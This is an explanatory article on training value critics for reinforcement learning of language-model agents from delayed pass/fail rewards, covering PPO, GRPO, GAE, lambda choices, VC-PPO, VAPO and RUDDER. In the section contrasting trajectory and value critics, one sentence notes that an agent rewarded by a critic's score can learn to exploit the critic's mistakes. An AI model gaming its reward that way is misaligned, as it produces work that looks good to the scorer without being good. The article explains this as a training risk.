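# Learning value critics from sparse, delayed outcomes in reinforcement learning

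## What a critic is and why late rewards make it hard to train

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by attempting it, receiving a numerical reward, and shifting its behaviour towards whatever earned more. A critic is a model that predicts how well an attempt will turn out. Critics have long been used in games and robot control. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives the example of AlphaGo, the Go program, which used one to guide its search. Critics were also a standard part of training large language models until methods that needed less computation replaced them. Researchers have recently returned to critics because language models now work as agents, on tasks where they take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether the attempt succeeded.

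### One attempt at fixing a bug

A coding agent is a language model that receives a bug report and a copy of the software, then issues commands to search for files, open them, edit lines, run programs and finally submit. Suppose it takes 50 actions, after which a test suite runs on the changed code. The attempt earns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained an agent of this kind in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. Fifty actions is an ordinary length, since most solved attempts in the runs that Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected in *SWE-Master* took between 20 and 60 turns.

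The agent's **policy**, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The **state** is the situation in which the agent chooses. Strictly, it includes every file and running process on the machine, but the agent cannot see most of these, so in practice "state" usually means the history so far: the bug report, each command, and each command's output (an observation). An action in this example is a whole command. The language model writes a command one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many papers treat each token as an action instead. The definitions hold in both cases. A **trajectory** is the full record of states, actions and observations up to the end.

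The 1 or 0 from the tests is a **terminal reward**, which comes only at the end. The **return** from a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Since the first 49 actions earn nothing, the return from every step is 1 in a passing attempt and 0 in a failing one. Some work multiplies later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return from the first step of a successful 50-action attempt would be only 0.61. Venkatraman and colleagues and *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) leave out the discount, and the numbers below are also undiscounted.

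The **value** of a state, $V(s)$, is the expected return from $s$ under the current policy. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, it is the probability of success. Suppose the agent has located the faulty function after 20 actions. If it continues from that point 100 times, sampling its actions as usual, and 60 of the runs pass, the value of that state is about 0.6.

To judge a single action, one more quantity is needed. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. The **advantage** is the difference:

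$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose that at action 21 the agent has an 80% chance of writing a small test that reproduces the bug, after which it succeeds 70% of the time. Otherwise it starts rewriting an unrelated module, after which it succeeds 20% of the time. The value is the average success rate, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. Subtracting this value from each action's success rate gives the test an advantage of +0.1 and the rewrite an advantage of −0.4. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes the advantage as measuring an action against the policy's default behaviour. A good action can therefore have a small advantage if the agent nearly always takes it, because the average is then close to that action's own success rate.

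### The same half-finished work can have two values

Value is defined by what a particular agent will do next, not by the quality of the work so far. *$V_0$* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. Two language models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, are told that $z - 4/z$ is purely imaginary and asked for the smallest possible value of $|z - 1 - i|$, rounded to an integer. Both correctly work out that $z$ lies either on the imaginary axis or on a circle of radius 2, and up to that point their solutions are mathematically the same. The larger model then uses the fact that the target point, $1 + i$, lies inside the circle and measures along the radius, getting $2 - \sqrt{2}$, about 0.59. The smaller model switches to a trigonometric substitution, gets lost in the algebra and answers wrongly. The shared half-solution therefore has a value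 near 1 for the larger model and near 0 for the smaller one.

The example is one hand-picked problem, but the point also follows from the definition. Manvi and colleagues note that a critic must therefore model both what earns a reward and how the policy will behave. Training keeps changing the policy, so the critic's model of its behavior goes out of date and needs continual updating.

### Two kinds of model called "critic"

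Papers use the word "critic" for two different things. A **value critic** predicts the value of intermediate states, mainly to assign credit during training. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads a partial solution to a maths problem and estimates the chance that the agent will finish it correctly. A **trajectory critic** scores a whole attempt, or a self-contained part of one, by its predicted success. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on records of a coding agent working with real users. This critic's scores are used to pick the best of several attempts, to stop trying once an attempt looks good enough, or to choose examples for further training.

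A trajectory critic scores finished work, so it doesn't have to predict what the agent will do next, and it should give the same patch the same score whoever wrote it. But if that score becomes the reward, an agent can learn to exploit the critic's mistakes. A value critic's prediction is harder because the outcome depends on what the agent does next, but its mistakes can do less harm, depending on how training uses it.

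### Four difficulties

Users seldom give feedback on an agent's work, and the feedback they give tends to come late and is often unreliable. Wang and colleagues call this supervision sparse, delayed and noisy. These are better counted as four problems, because "sparse" covers two separate ones.

**Delay** means that the reward comes after many actions. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey by Zhang (2026), reports that agents in one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. One wrong command at turn 3 can make such an attempt fail, and the dozens of reasonable commands after it then receive the same final reward of 0. The critic has to learn the value of every state in the attempt from that single bit of evidence.

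Success can also be rare. Golubev and colleagues ran their untrained model ten times on each of 7,249 tasks and kept the 6,548 attempts that passed, about 9% of the total. If every task were equally hard, an agent with that success rate would fail all ten attempts on about 39% of the tasks. The real share would be higher because difficulty is uneven. Song and colleagues, for example, found that their agents either always solved or always failed most of the issues they tried. A critic trained on such data has few successes to learn from.

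**Scarce labels** differ from rare success in that many attempts have no recorded outcome, good or bad. Wang and colleagues gathered 151,837 segments of real use, each running from a user's request to the agent's signal that it had finished. They could link only 6% to a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) whose acceptance or rejection was known. A finer measure, the share of the agent's lines that survived into the final merged code, was available for only 4%.

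The fourth difficulty is **noise**, where a label exists but misstates what happened. For example, a maintainer may merge a pull request after the user has thrown out the agent's changes and written the fix by hand. The merge still counts as a success for every segment of agent work linked to it. Automatic tests can also be noisy. Golubev and colleagues ran each task's tests 50 times and discarded the tasks with inconsistent results. The inconsistencies came mostly from calls to outside services and rounding in arithmetic.

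These problems need different remedies. Where a test suite exists, more computation can reduce the first two, because the agent can always make another attempt or restart from the middle of an old one. More computation doesn't help with a conversation that ended months ago and has no recorded outcome.

### The actor-critic loop and PPO

The classic way to use a value critic is the actor-critic loop, in which "actor" is another name for the policy. The agent makes a batch of attempts. The critic predicts a value for each state that the agent passed through. The training program compares those predictions with what happened, and so gets an estimated advantage $\hat{A}_t$ for each action. It then adjusts the policy to make actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, adjusts the critic to predict better, and starts again. The policy's adjustment follows the policy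 gradient, the direction in which small changes to its parameters $\theta$ raise the expected reward:

$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_t$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions in the batch, and $p_t$ is the probability that the policy gave to action $t$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log p_t$ points in the direction that raises this probability fastest. The update therefore moves the parameters in that direction when the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative.

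The simplest estimate of the advantage is the return minus the critic's prediction, $R - V(s_t)$. If the critic predicted 0.6 for the state before action 21, that action is credited with +0.4 if the attempt passes and −0.6 if it fails. The number subtracted is called a baseline. Without it, every action in a passing attempt is credited with +1, even on easy tasks that were going to pass anyway, and the gradient becomes very noisy.

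Subtracting a baseline does not bias the gradient, provided the baseline does not depend on the action. Action probabilities always sum to one, so a push applied equally to every action cancels out on average. A poor critic used only as a baseline therefore makes the gradient noisier but leaves it correct on average, as Venkatraman and colleagues note. This protection weakens when the critic's predictions also replace part of the return, as in generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which blends observed returns with critic predictions.

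The best-known version of the loop is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Collecting attempts is expensive, so one would like to take several training steps on each batch. Done naively, this tends to move the policy much too far. PPO tracks the ratio $r_t$ between an action's probability under the new policy and under the policy that collected the data, and maximises

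$$\min\left(r_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. If a good action had probability 0.30, the incentive to raise it stops at 0.36. If a bad action had probability 0.30, the incentive to lower it stops at 0.24. The effect was large in the original experiments on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. The method averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no such limit.

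### Replacing the critic with a group average

Those robot policies were tiny networks. When the policy is a large language model, the critic is usually another model of about the same size, which adds a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives this as one reason for dropping the critic. The other is that when only the last token receives a reward, it is hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. The paper's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), keeps PPO's clipping but takes its baseline from the agent's other attempts at the same task.

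Suppose the coding agent tries to fix the same bug four times and passes once. The mean reward is 0.25, and this **group-average baseline** is subtracted from each reward. The original method also divides the result by the group's standard deviation, here 0.43.

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
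| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Averaging the rewards from several attempts at the same task requires no second model. The average is a fair estimate of how hard the task is for the current policy, so it cannot go out of date. But training has to wait for the slowest attempt. And if all the attempts in a group of four fail, every action gets an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

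The larger problem is that GRPO applies a single number to every token in an attempt. Suppose attempt 2 located the faulty function in its first 20 actions and then, at action 21, began rewriting an unrelated module. GRPO gives the search and the blunder the same −0.25. An accurate critic would have estimated the value at 0.25 at the start, 0.6 once the agent found the function, 0.2 after the blunder and 0 at the end. Crediting each action with the change in value it caused gives the first 20 actions a total of +0.35, the blunder −0.40 and the last 29 actions a total of −0.20. These credits still sum to −0.25, but the blunder now receives most of the negative credit.

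Uniform credit is cruder than that but still works. Good actions turn up more often in passing attempts than in failing ones, so with enough attempts the errors average out. Golubev and colleagues used a variant of GRPO, with no critic, to raise their agent's score from 20% to 39% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. An ordinary critic doesn't reliably do better. In experiments by Venkatraman and colleagues, one did better than the group average on a mixture of reasoning puzzles but slightly worse on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs.

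The reason to use a critic is that the more actions an attempt contains, the less can be learned from its outcome about any one of them, and the more attempts it takes for the errors to average out. Shan and colleagues expect uniform credit to limit what training can achieve as tasks get longer, and they see the move away from critics as a response to bad critics, not as proof that critics are unnecessary. But a critic helps only if it compares neighbouring states correctly, and *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) identifies this as the part that remains difficult when critics learn from sparse outcomes. In the example, a critic that gave the states before and after action 21 the same value, 0.4, would have assigned the blunder no blame.

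## Turning one final outcome into targets for every earlier step

To blame the right action, a critic needs different values for the states on either side of it, and it has to learn them from attempts that each end in a single 1 or 0. The training itself is ordinary regression. The program shows the critic a state $s_t$, the critic outputs a prediction $V(s_t)$, and the program adjusts the critic to shrink the squared gap between that prediction and a target $\hat{V}_t$:

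$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } \left(V(s_t) - \hat{V}_t\right)^2$$

In the bug-fixing example the tests supply one number, and the program needs 50 targets.

### Copying the final result to every state

The simplest method gives every state in an attempt the same target, 1 if the attempt passed and 0 if it failed. This is the **Monte Carlo target**, $\hat{V}_t = R$, where $R$ is the final reward and there is no discount. Even a state just after a blunder gets a target of 1 if the agent recovers and passes. These targets still work because the prediction that minimises squared error is their average. If the agent passes from a group of similar states 60% of the time, the best single prediction for them is 0.6, which is their true average value.

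Venkatraman and colleagues describe this target as unbiased but possibly high in variance. A single pass-or-fail result from a state worth 0.6 has a standard deviation of 0.49, so even an average over 100 attempts is typically off by about 0.05. A Monte Carlo value is less noisy because it averages several results, but it requires fresh runs from the same state. A language agent almost never produces the same history twice, so the network itself has to average outcomes across histories that it represents similarly.

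### Borrowing the critic's next prediction

**One-step temporal-difference (TD) learning** takes its target from the critic itself:

$$\hat{V}_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for action $t$, which is zero until the end, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A state should be worth what the states after it are worth on average. The gap between the target and the current prediction is the TD error, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. The last state of an attempt gets the real result as its target, and every other target is bootstrapped from the critic's prediction for the next state.

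Bootstrapping can make better use of scarce data. Suppose ten attempts reach a point where the agent has reproduced the bug, and seven of them pass. One of the three that fail got there by reading the project's change log, which no other attempt did. Monte Carlo training pulls the value of the change-log state towards 0, because the only attempt through it failed. One-step TD pulls it towards 0.7, because it led to a state from which seven in ten attempts pass. TD's estimate is better if the route no longer matters once the agent has reproduced the bug. For a language agent, the route stays in the history, so the gain again depends on the network treating the ten histories alike.

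TD learning is slow when outcomes are delayed. If the program stored a separate value for each state and updated them all together, a success would affect states only one step further back on each pass. The value of the first state in a 50-action attempt would not change until the fiftieth pass. Each update also usually closes only part of the gap between the estimate and its target. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the number of updates TD needs to correct its errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps of delay. In Monte Carlo learning, the number of states whose estimates a delayed reward disturbs can also grow exponentially with the delay.

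### Blending the two with lambda

Between these extremes, the program can wait $k$ steps before it turns to the critic. The corresponding estimate of the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = -V(s_t) + \sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l r_{t+l} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k})$$

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) uses every $k$ at once. If $D$ actions remain, including the current one, the blend is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=1}^{D} w_k\,\hat{A}_t^{(k)}$$

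The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weights. Each estimate with $k$ below $D$ gets $w_k = (1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$. The last one, which contains the real outcome and no later prediction, gets $w_D = \lambda^{D-1}$, so that the weights sum to one. The same quantity has a much simpler form as a fading sum of TD errors:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

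A program can compute $\hat{A}_t$ in one backward sweep, using $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\hat{A}_{t+1}$. Adding $V(s_t)$ gives the $\lambda$-return, and training a critic on this target is called **TD($\lambda$)**. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the one-step TD target, and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the Monte Carlo target because the intermediate predictions cancel.

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in five actions, the tests pass, and rewards are not discounted. The table shows the critic's prediction before each action and the action's advantage under each choice of $\lambda$.

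| Action | Prediction before it | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for the error message | 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.42 | +0.50 |
| 2. Edit the wrong file | 0.6 | −0.30 | +0.34 | +0.40 |
| 3. Undo that and open the right file | 0.3 | +0.40 | +0.68 | +0.70 |
| 4. Correct the function | 0.7 | +0.10 | +0.29 | +0.30 |
| 5. Submit | 0.8 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

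The middle column is calculated backwards from the last action. The prediction before submitting was 0.8 and the result was 1, so submitting has an advantage of 0.2. Action 4 raised the prediction by 0.1, and adding 95% of the next action's advantage gives $0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.29$. The same rule gives action 3 an advantage of $0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.29 = 0.68$, and it applies to the earlier actions too. With $\lambda = 0$, the critic's targets for the five states are 0.6, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.95$, they are 0.92, 0.94, 0.98, 0.99 and 1, and with $\lambda = 1$, they are all 1.

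The edit to the wrong file gets a negative advantage only when $\lambda = 0$. Under the other two settings its advantage is positive because the attempt passed, and the correction has to come from other attempts in which the same edit ended in failure. But the negative advantage under $\lambda = 0$ depends entirely on the critic's prediction of 0.3 for the state after the edit. If the agent nearly always notices such a slip, the true value of that state might be 0.6. The correct advantages would then be 0 for the edit and only +0.1 for the recovery, and with the same critic, even a thousand more attempts would not bring the estimates closer to those numbers.

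### Bias against variance

Variance is the scatter of an estimate around its average, and bias is the gap between that average and the right answer. More data averages out variance but not bias. Schulman and colleagues, in the paper that introduced GAE, regard bias as more harmful because, even with unlimited samples, it can stop training from converging or lead it to a poor policy. The policy gradient is unbiased with $\lambda = 1$ however bad the critic is, but with $\lambda = 0$ it is unbiased only if the critic is exactly right.

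The discount factor also trades bias for variance. Setting $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks distant rewards, which biases the gradient even when the critic is perfect, whereas setting $\lambda$ below 1 adds bias only to the extent that the critic is wrong. This is probably why Schulman and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ was much lower than the best $\gamma$.

How much bias is worth accepting depends on how many attempts go into each update. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measure this by the cosine of the angle between the estimated gradient and the true one, which is 1 when they point the same way. For a batch of $B$ attempts, the expected cosine is roughly

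$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

The ceiling $c$ measures how well the estimate points in the right direction on average, so a bad critic lowers it. The noise scale $\nu$ measures how much the estimates scatter. A bigger batch shrinks $\nu/B$ but cannot raise $c$. In a simulated running robot, the noise scale of GRPO, which has no critic, rose from 144 for attempts of 5 steps to 4,032 for attempts of 200 steps. At the higher noise scale, the expected cosine for a batch of 1,024 attempts is at most 0.45.

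The formula predicts that bootstrapping helps with small batches and loses its advantage with large ones. Results from more than 1,200 training runs mostly matched this prediction. PPO usually led at small batch sizes. GRPO eventually overtook PPO with heavy bootstrapping in six of seven settings, but it overtook two versions with lighter bootstrapping in only three of eight, all of them control tasks of 25 steps or fewer. For language agents working in a terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512 attempts, and the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. One PPO version matched GRPO's score with about a quarter of the computation (91 GPU-hours against 342). These terminal results come from one training run per setting. The critics could also see the hidden tests, so the results show what a well-informed critic can do.

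### How the final result fades

GAE gives the real outcome a weight of $\lambda^{D-1}$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, this weight is 0.81 for the first action in the five-step example, but only about 0.006 for an action 100 steps before the outcome. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.99 slows the decay, but the weight still falls to about 0.00004 over 1000 steps. A reasoning model can easily write several thousand tokens before its answer, so whether the answer was right would have almost no direct effect on the targets for the first tokens.

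A discount factor of 0.99 shrinks the outcome's weight by the same arithmetic, but it also shrinks the value itself, so a state 1,000 steps before a certain success is worth 0.00004. Fading through $\lambda$ leaves the value unchanged and shifts the lost weight to the critic's predictions for nearby states. This does no harm if those predictions are accurate, but they are least reliable far from the outcome, where the method depends on them most. *From Outcomes to Steps* compared a PPO critic's ranking of possible actions with Monte Carlo estimates and found it close to chance for decisions far from the outcome. Most work on language models sets $\gamma$ to 1, which leaves $\lambda$ as the only source of fading.

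The weight an early step gives the final result also depends on whether a step is a whole command or a single token. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) computes one of its two advantage estimates by applying $\lambda$ only at the last token of each turn, so the weight doesn't shrink within a turn. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and 50 turns, the first turn would keep a weight of 0.08 on the final result. Applying the same $\lambda$ at every token would reduce that weight to almost zero.

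Another solution is to set $\lambda$ according to the length of the attempt. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, start from the weights on successive TD errors, $1, \lambda, \lambda^2, \dots$, which add up to $1/(1-\lambda)$. This sum is a rough measure of how many steps ahead the estimate looks. With $\lambda = 0.95$ it is 20, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 10,000. Yue and colleagues instead make it proportional to the length $L$, so that $1/(1-\lambda) = \alpha L$, which gives **length-adaptive GAE**:

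$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The first token's weight on the final result is then approximately

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}\right)^{L} \approx e^{-1/\alpha}$$

The first token's weight depends on $\alpha$ but not on the length of the response. With $\alpha = 0.4$, $\lambda$ is 0.9975 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.99975 for one of 10,000, and the first token's weight is about 0.08 in both cases. Wei and colleagues compared heavy bootstrapping, using a value of $\alpha$ that gave a weight of 0.000045, with lighter bootstrapping, using values that gave weights of 0.14 and 0.51.

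A constant weight on the final outcome can still be too small to be useful. Yue and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.05$, which makes the weight $e^{-1/\alpha}$ about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, so the first tokens still learned almost entirely from the critic. Their method did extend the estimate's horizon, from 20 tokens to 500 for a response of 10,000 tokens.

### A coding critic with discounted outcomes

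In April 2025 the developers of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, released a critic to choose among several attempts at the same bug. As Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, describes it, the target for the last action is 1 if all the unit tests pass and 0 otherwise. Each earlier target comes from the one after it:

$$r_t = \gamma\, r_{t+1}, \qquad \gamma = 0.99$$

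These targets are discounted Monte Carlo returns, although Wang calls the method temporal-difference (TD) learning. TD learning would bootstrap, computing each target from the critic's own prediction for the next state. Wang's formula uses the next label instead, so unrolling it gives $r_t = 0.99^{T-t} R$ for an attempt of $T$ actions. This avoids the bias of training a critic on its own inaccurate predictions, but keeps the noise of a single outcome. A perfectly trained TD critic with the same discount would reach the same values, so the difference is in how the critic learns.

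Discounting makes a critic's intermediate scores mix the chance of success with closeness to the end. A state with a 90% chance of success and 60 actions to go has an average target of about 0.49, while one with a 60% chance and 10 actions to go has an average target of 0.54. A critic that learned these targets perfectly would score the second state higher, even though success is less likely from there. The discount disappears at the last action, so the scores there are easier to use for comparing finished attempts.

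OpenHands used the critic, a 32-billion-parameter coding model with an added output layer for the prediction, to choose among whole attempts. With five attempts to choose from, this raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.6% to 66.4%. The gain is evidence that this critic can judge whole attempts, but not that its intermediate scores assign credit correctly. Wang mentions credit assignment only as a possible future use.

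### Why PPO collapsed on long answers

By early 2025 many researchers had stopped using critics for long reasoning, because PPO with the usual settings made models worse. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, reproduced the failure with a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). As training began, accuracy fell and the answers became much shorter. They trace this to two practices carried over from earlier work: starting the critic as a copy of a reward model, which scores finished answers, and using $\lambda = 0.95$ for both the policy and the critic.

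A reward model learns to score only complete answers, and it tends to give lower scores to text that stops earlier. When used as a critic, it therefore predicts higher values as an answer gets longer, even when the chance of success hasn't changed, so each token seems to raise that chance slightly. GAE adds up the TD errors that follow a token, so earlier tokens collect more undeserved credit than later ones. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern when they plotted advantage against token position. Because the automatic checker did not favor short answers, they concluded that the skewed advantages had caused the answers to get shorter. With $\lambda = 1$ for the policy, the faulty critic would have served only as a baseline.

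Yuan and colleagues address the bad start with **value pretraining**. They freeze the policy, generate answers with it, and train only the critic, using Monte Carlo targets. The critic's error falls quickly at first, as its predictions move into the right range. It then falls slowly, which they interpret as the critic learning which tokens help. Answers no longer collapsed when policy training started from a pretrained critic. After 100 steps of policy training, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The drop at 150 steps may reflect overfitting.

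**Decoupled GAE** keeps the final result from fading in the critic's targets by using separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. The critic uses $\lambda = 1$, so the final result reaches every token at full strength. The policy uses a lower $\lambda$ to limit the noise in its updates. The argument is that regression tolerates noisy targets well because it averages them, while noise in the policy gradient can make the policy worse.

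With both remedies, which together make up the method VC-PPO, accuracy rose from 5.6% for plain PPO to 41.9%. GRPO reached 35.8%. The best $\lambda$ for the policy was just below 1:

| $\lambda$ for the policy (critic fixed at 1) | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.00 | 29.4% |

Yuan and colleagues also argue that any value function can go into this estimate without biasing the policy gradient, but their derivation shows this only for the baseline, $V(s_t)$. The predictions for later states stay in the formula and add bias when they are wrong. The experiment suggests only that this bias was worth accepting with this critic.

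*VAPO* followed a month later from the same company, ByteDance, and added length-adaptive GAE and several other changes. Yue and colleagues then removed the changes one at a time, which gives a rough idea of what each contributed on the 2024 AIME problems:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 60 |
| Fixed $\lambda$ for the policy | 45 |
| Without decoupled GAE | 33 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
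| Plain PPO | 5 |

The other four changes, which concern exploration, the weighting of tokens and the use of correct answers, each added between 5 and 14 points. The best earlier method without a critic had scored 50. Newer models score far higher than all of these, but the differences are still informative. Without value pretraining, all the other changes together yielded only 11 points, because the collapse cancelled their gains. That figure applies to a critic that begins as a reward model, and a critic with a different starting point may need less pretraining.

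### Testing the recipe one step at a time

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time. Training ran for 1,500 rounds of 1,024 attempts. A working method should bring the success rate on such a small set close to 100%, and if it doesn't, the fault lies in the training. They started with ordinary PPO and added changes one at a time, keeping each one, while tracking accuracy on the 2025 AIME to check for overfitting. They report their results as training curves, so the table describes the outcomes in words.

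| Change | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each token's change in probability, not the ratio | Reward rose, then collapsed | Stable with $\lambda = 1$, unstable with 0.99 |
| Keep predictions between 0 and 1 | Critic predicted impossible values, and training was unstable | Reward approached 1, even with $\lambda = 0.99$ |
| Critic learns from the final result ($\lambda = 1$) | Less stable reward | Steadier and faster learning |
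| Stop rescaling advantages in each batch | Advantages grew as the policy neared perfection | Similar reward, less overfitting |
| Length-adaptive $\lambda$ for the policy, $\alpha = 0.4$ | Fixed 0.99 overfitted, and 1 was slow | Faster than 1, with less overfitting than 0.99 |

The change to clipping came first because PPO's limit on ratios treats tokens unevenly. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but from 0.001 to only 0.0012. The replacement, DPPO, allows every token the same absolute change in probability. Without this change, which doesn't involve the critic, PPO collapsed even at $\lambda = 1$, where the critic cannot bias the gradient. Some failures that people have blamed on critics may therefore have come from the policy update.

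Qi and colleagues then kept $\lambda$ at 0.99 as a stress test, since this lets the critic's errors affect the policy update. An average of zeros and ones must lie between 0 and 1, but a standard critic can output any number. Their first fix was to pass the raw output $z$ through $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(z)$, which keeps it in range and was enough to make training stable.

Researchers often judge a critic by its explained variance, the share of the variation in the targets that its predictions account for. With bootstrapped targets, this share rose to nearly 1 while the policy was still training badly. The targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, so the critic was largely learning to predict its own outputs. Measured against real outcomes, explained variance was lower and more believable. A high value therefore means little unless readers know what the targets were.

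Many PPO implementations rescale advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. The argument against this is that advantages should shrink as the policy improves, because an agent that nearly always succeeds has little left to learn. Dividing by the standard deviation instead enlarges the tiny, mostly random differences that remain to the same scale as earlier advantages. Subtracting the mean can also turn a small positive advantage negative.

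In a further experiment, giving the critic the reference answer sped up training but also led to earlier overfitting. Pretraining the critic made no difference in this small test, although Qi and colleagues used 15 rounds of it in larger ones.

The larger tests used about 40,300 problems with the small model, and a different set with two models of 30 billion parameters. The older recipe in these tests already used Monte Carlo targets and length-adaptive GAE, so the new one differed only in its bounded predictions and unscaled advantages. The new recipe did better in every case, and on one of the 30-billion-parameter models the older one stopped improving after the first 100 steps. Against a group-average baseline with 16 attempts per problem, the new method did better on the small model and one of the large ones, and roughly tied on the other. It used one attempt per problem, but the total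 number of attempts was the same, and the comparison didn't count the compute used to train the critic. All of the tasks were single answers to maths problems or written prompts, so none involved an agent taking dozens of actions.

Yuan, Yue, Qi and Wei, each with their colleagues, train the critic on the final result with $\lambda = 1$, as does *Multiscale Policy Optimization*, which works with agents of up to 50 turns. They disagree about which $\lambda$ to use for the policy. Venkatraman and colleagues use $\lambda = 1$ there too, and advise against lower values for language models because of the bias they introduce. In Yuan's experiments, using $\lambda = 1$ for the policy lowered the score by 12 points. In Wei's control tasks, it performed almost the same as light bootstrapping at every batch size. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the best $\lambda$ depends on how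 noisy the gradient is and how good the critic is, and the experiments differ in both. A reasonable starting point is light bootstrapping for small batches and $\lambda = 1$ when attempts are plentiful or the critic may be unreliable.

### RUDDER: paying each step for the change in prediction

RUDDER handles delay by moving the reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues train a network to predict the final return from the sequence so far, $\hat{G}_t$, and then pay each step the amount by which it changed the prediction:

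$$\tilde{r}_t = \hat{G}_t - \hat{G}_{t-1}$$

With $\hat{G}$ set to 0 before the first step, these per-step rewards add up to the last prediction, and a correction at the end makes the total equal the real return. In the paper's example, a watch repairer must decide whether a brand is worth repairing. The answer depends partly on delivery costs that arrive much later, mixed with unrelated costs such as those from bad-weather delays. If the expected delivery cost for that brand is charged at the moment of repair, the repairer can judge the decision from that one number. In the ideal case, no step changes the expected rewards still to come, so an action's value can be learned by averaging its immediate rewards.

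If the predictions matched those in the five-step table, RUDDER's redistributed rewards would be the $\lambda = 0$ column, with the starting 0.5 added to the first step. The edit to the wrong file would receive $-0.3$. Unlike one-step TD, RUDDER trains its predictor on the real returns of completed attempts rather than on its own later predictions. For a language agent, whose state is already the whole history, this comes close to training a critic with $\lambda = 1$ and then using $\lambda = 0$ for the policy.

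Unlike this combination, RUDDER guarantees that the best policy stays the same even if the predictor is poor. The rewards it assigns to the steps always add up to the true return, so maximising their total is the same as maximising the return. Judging an action only by its own assigned reward is faster, but it is right only when the predictor is accurate.

A predictor can also be accurate and still credit the wrong step. If the last state shows everything the agent achieved, the network can predict the outcome from that state alone, and the actions that earned the reward get no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away, and they counter it by giving the network the differences between consecutive steps instead of the states. They also chose an LSTM, a network with a running memory, because its prediction tends to stay constant until an event worth storing occurs. If two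 neighbouring predictions share an error, subtracting one from the other removes it.

On three small artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than TD($\lambda$) and the other methods in the comparison, and its lead grew with the delay. Its advantage over PPO on 52 Atari games was more modest. RUDDER learned faster in 32 of them and had the higher final score in 29. The clearest gains came in four games chosen for their delayed rewards. The paper reports that the extra network takes time to train, handles very long sequences poorly and can produce false rewards. The Atari games had to be split into chunks of 500 frames.

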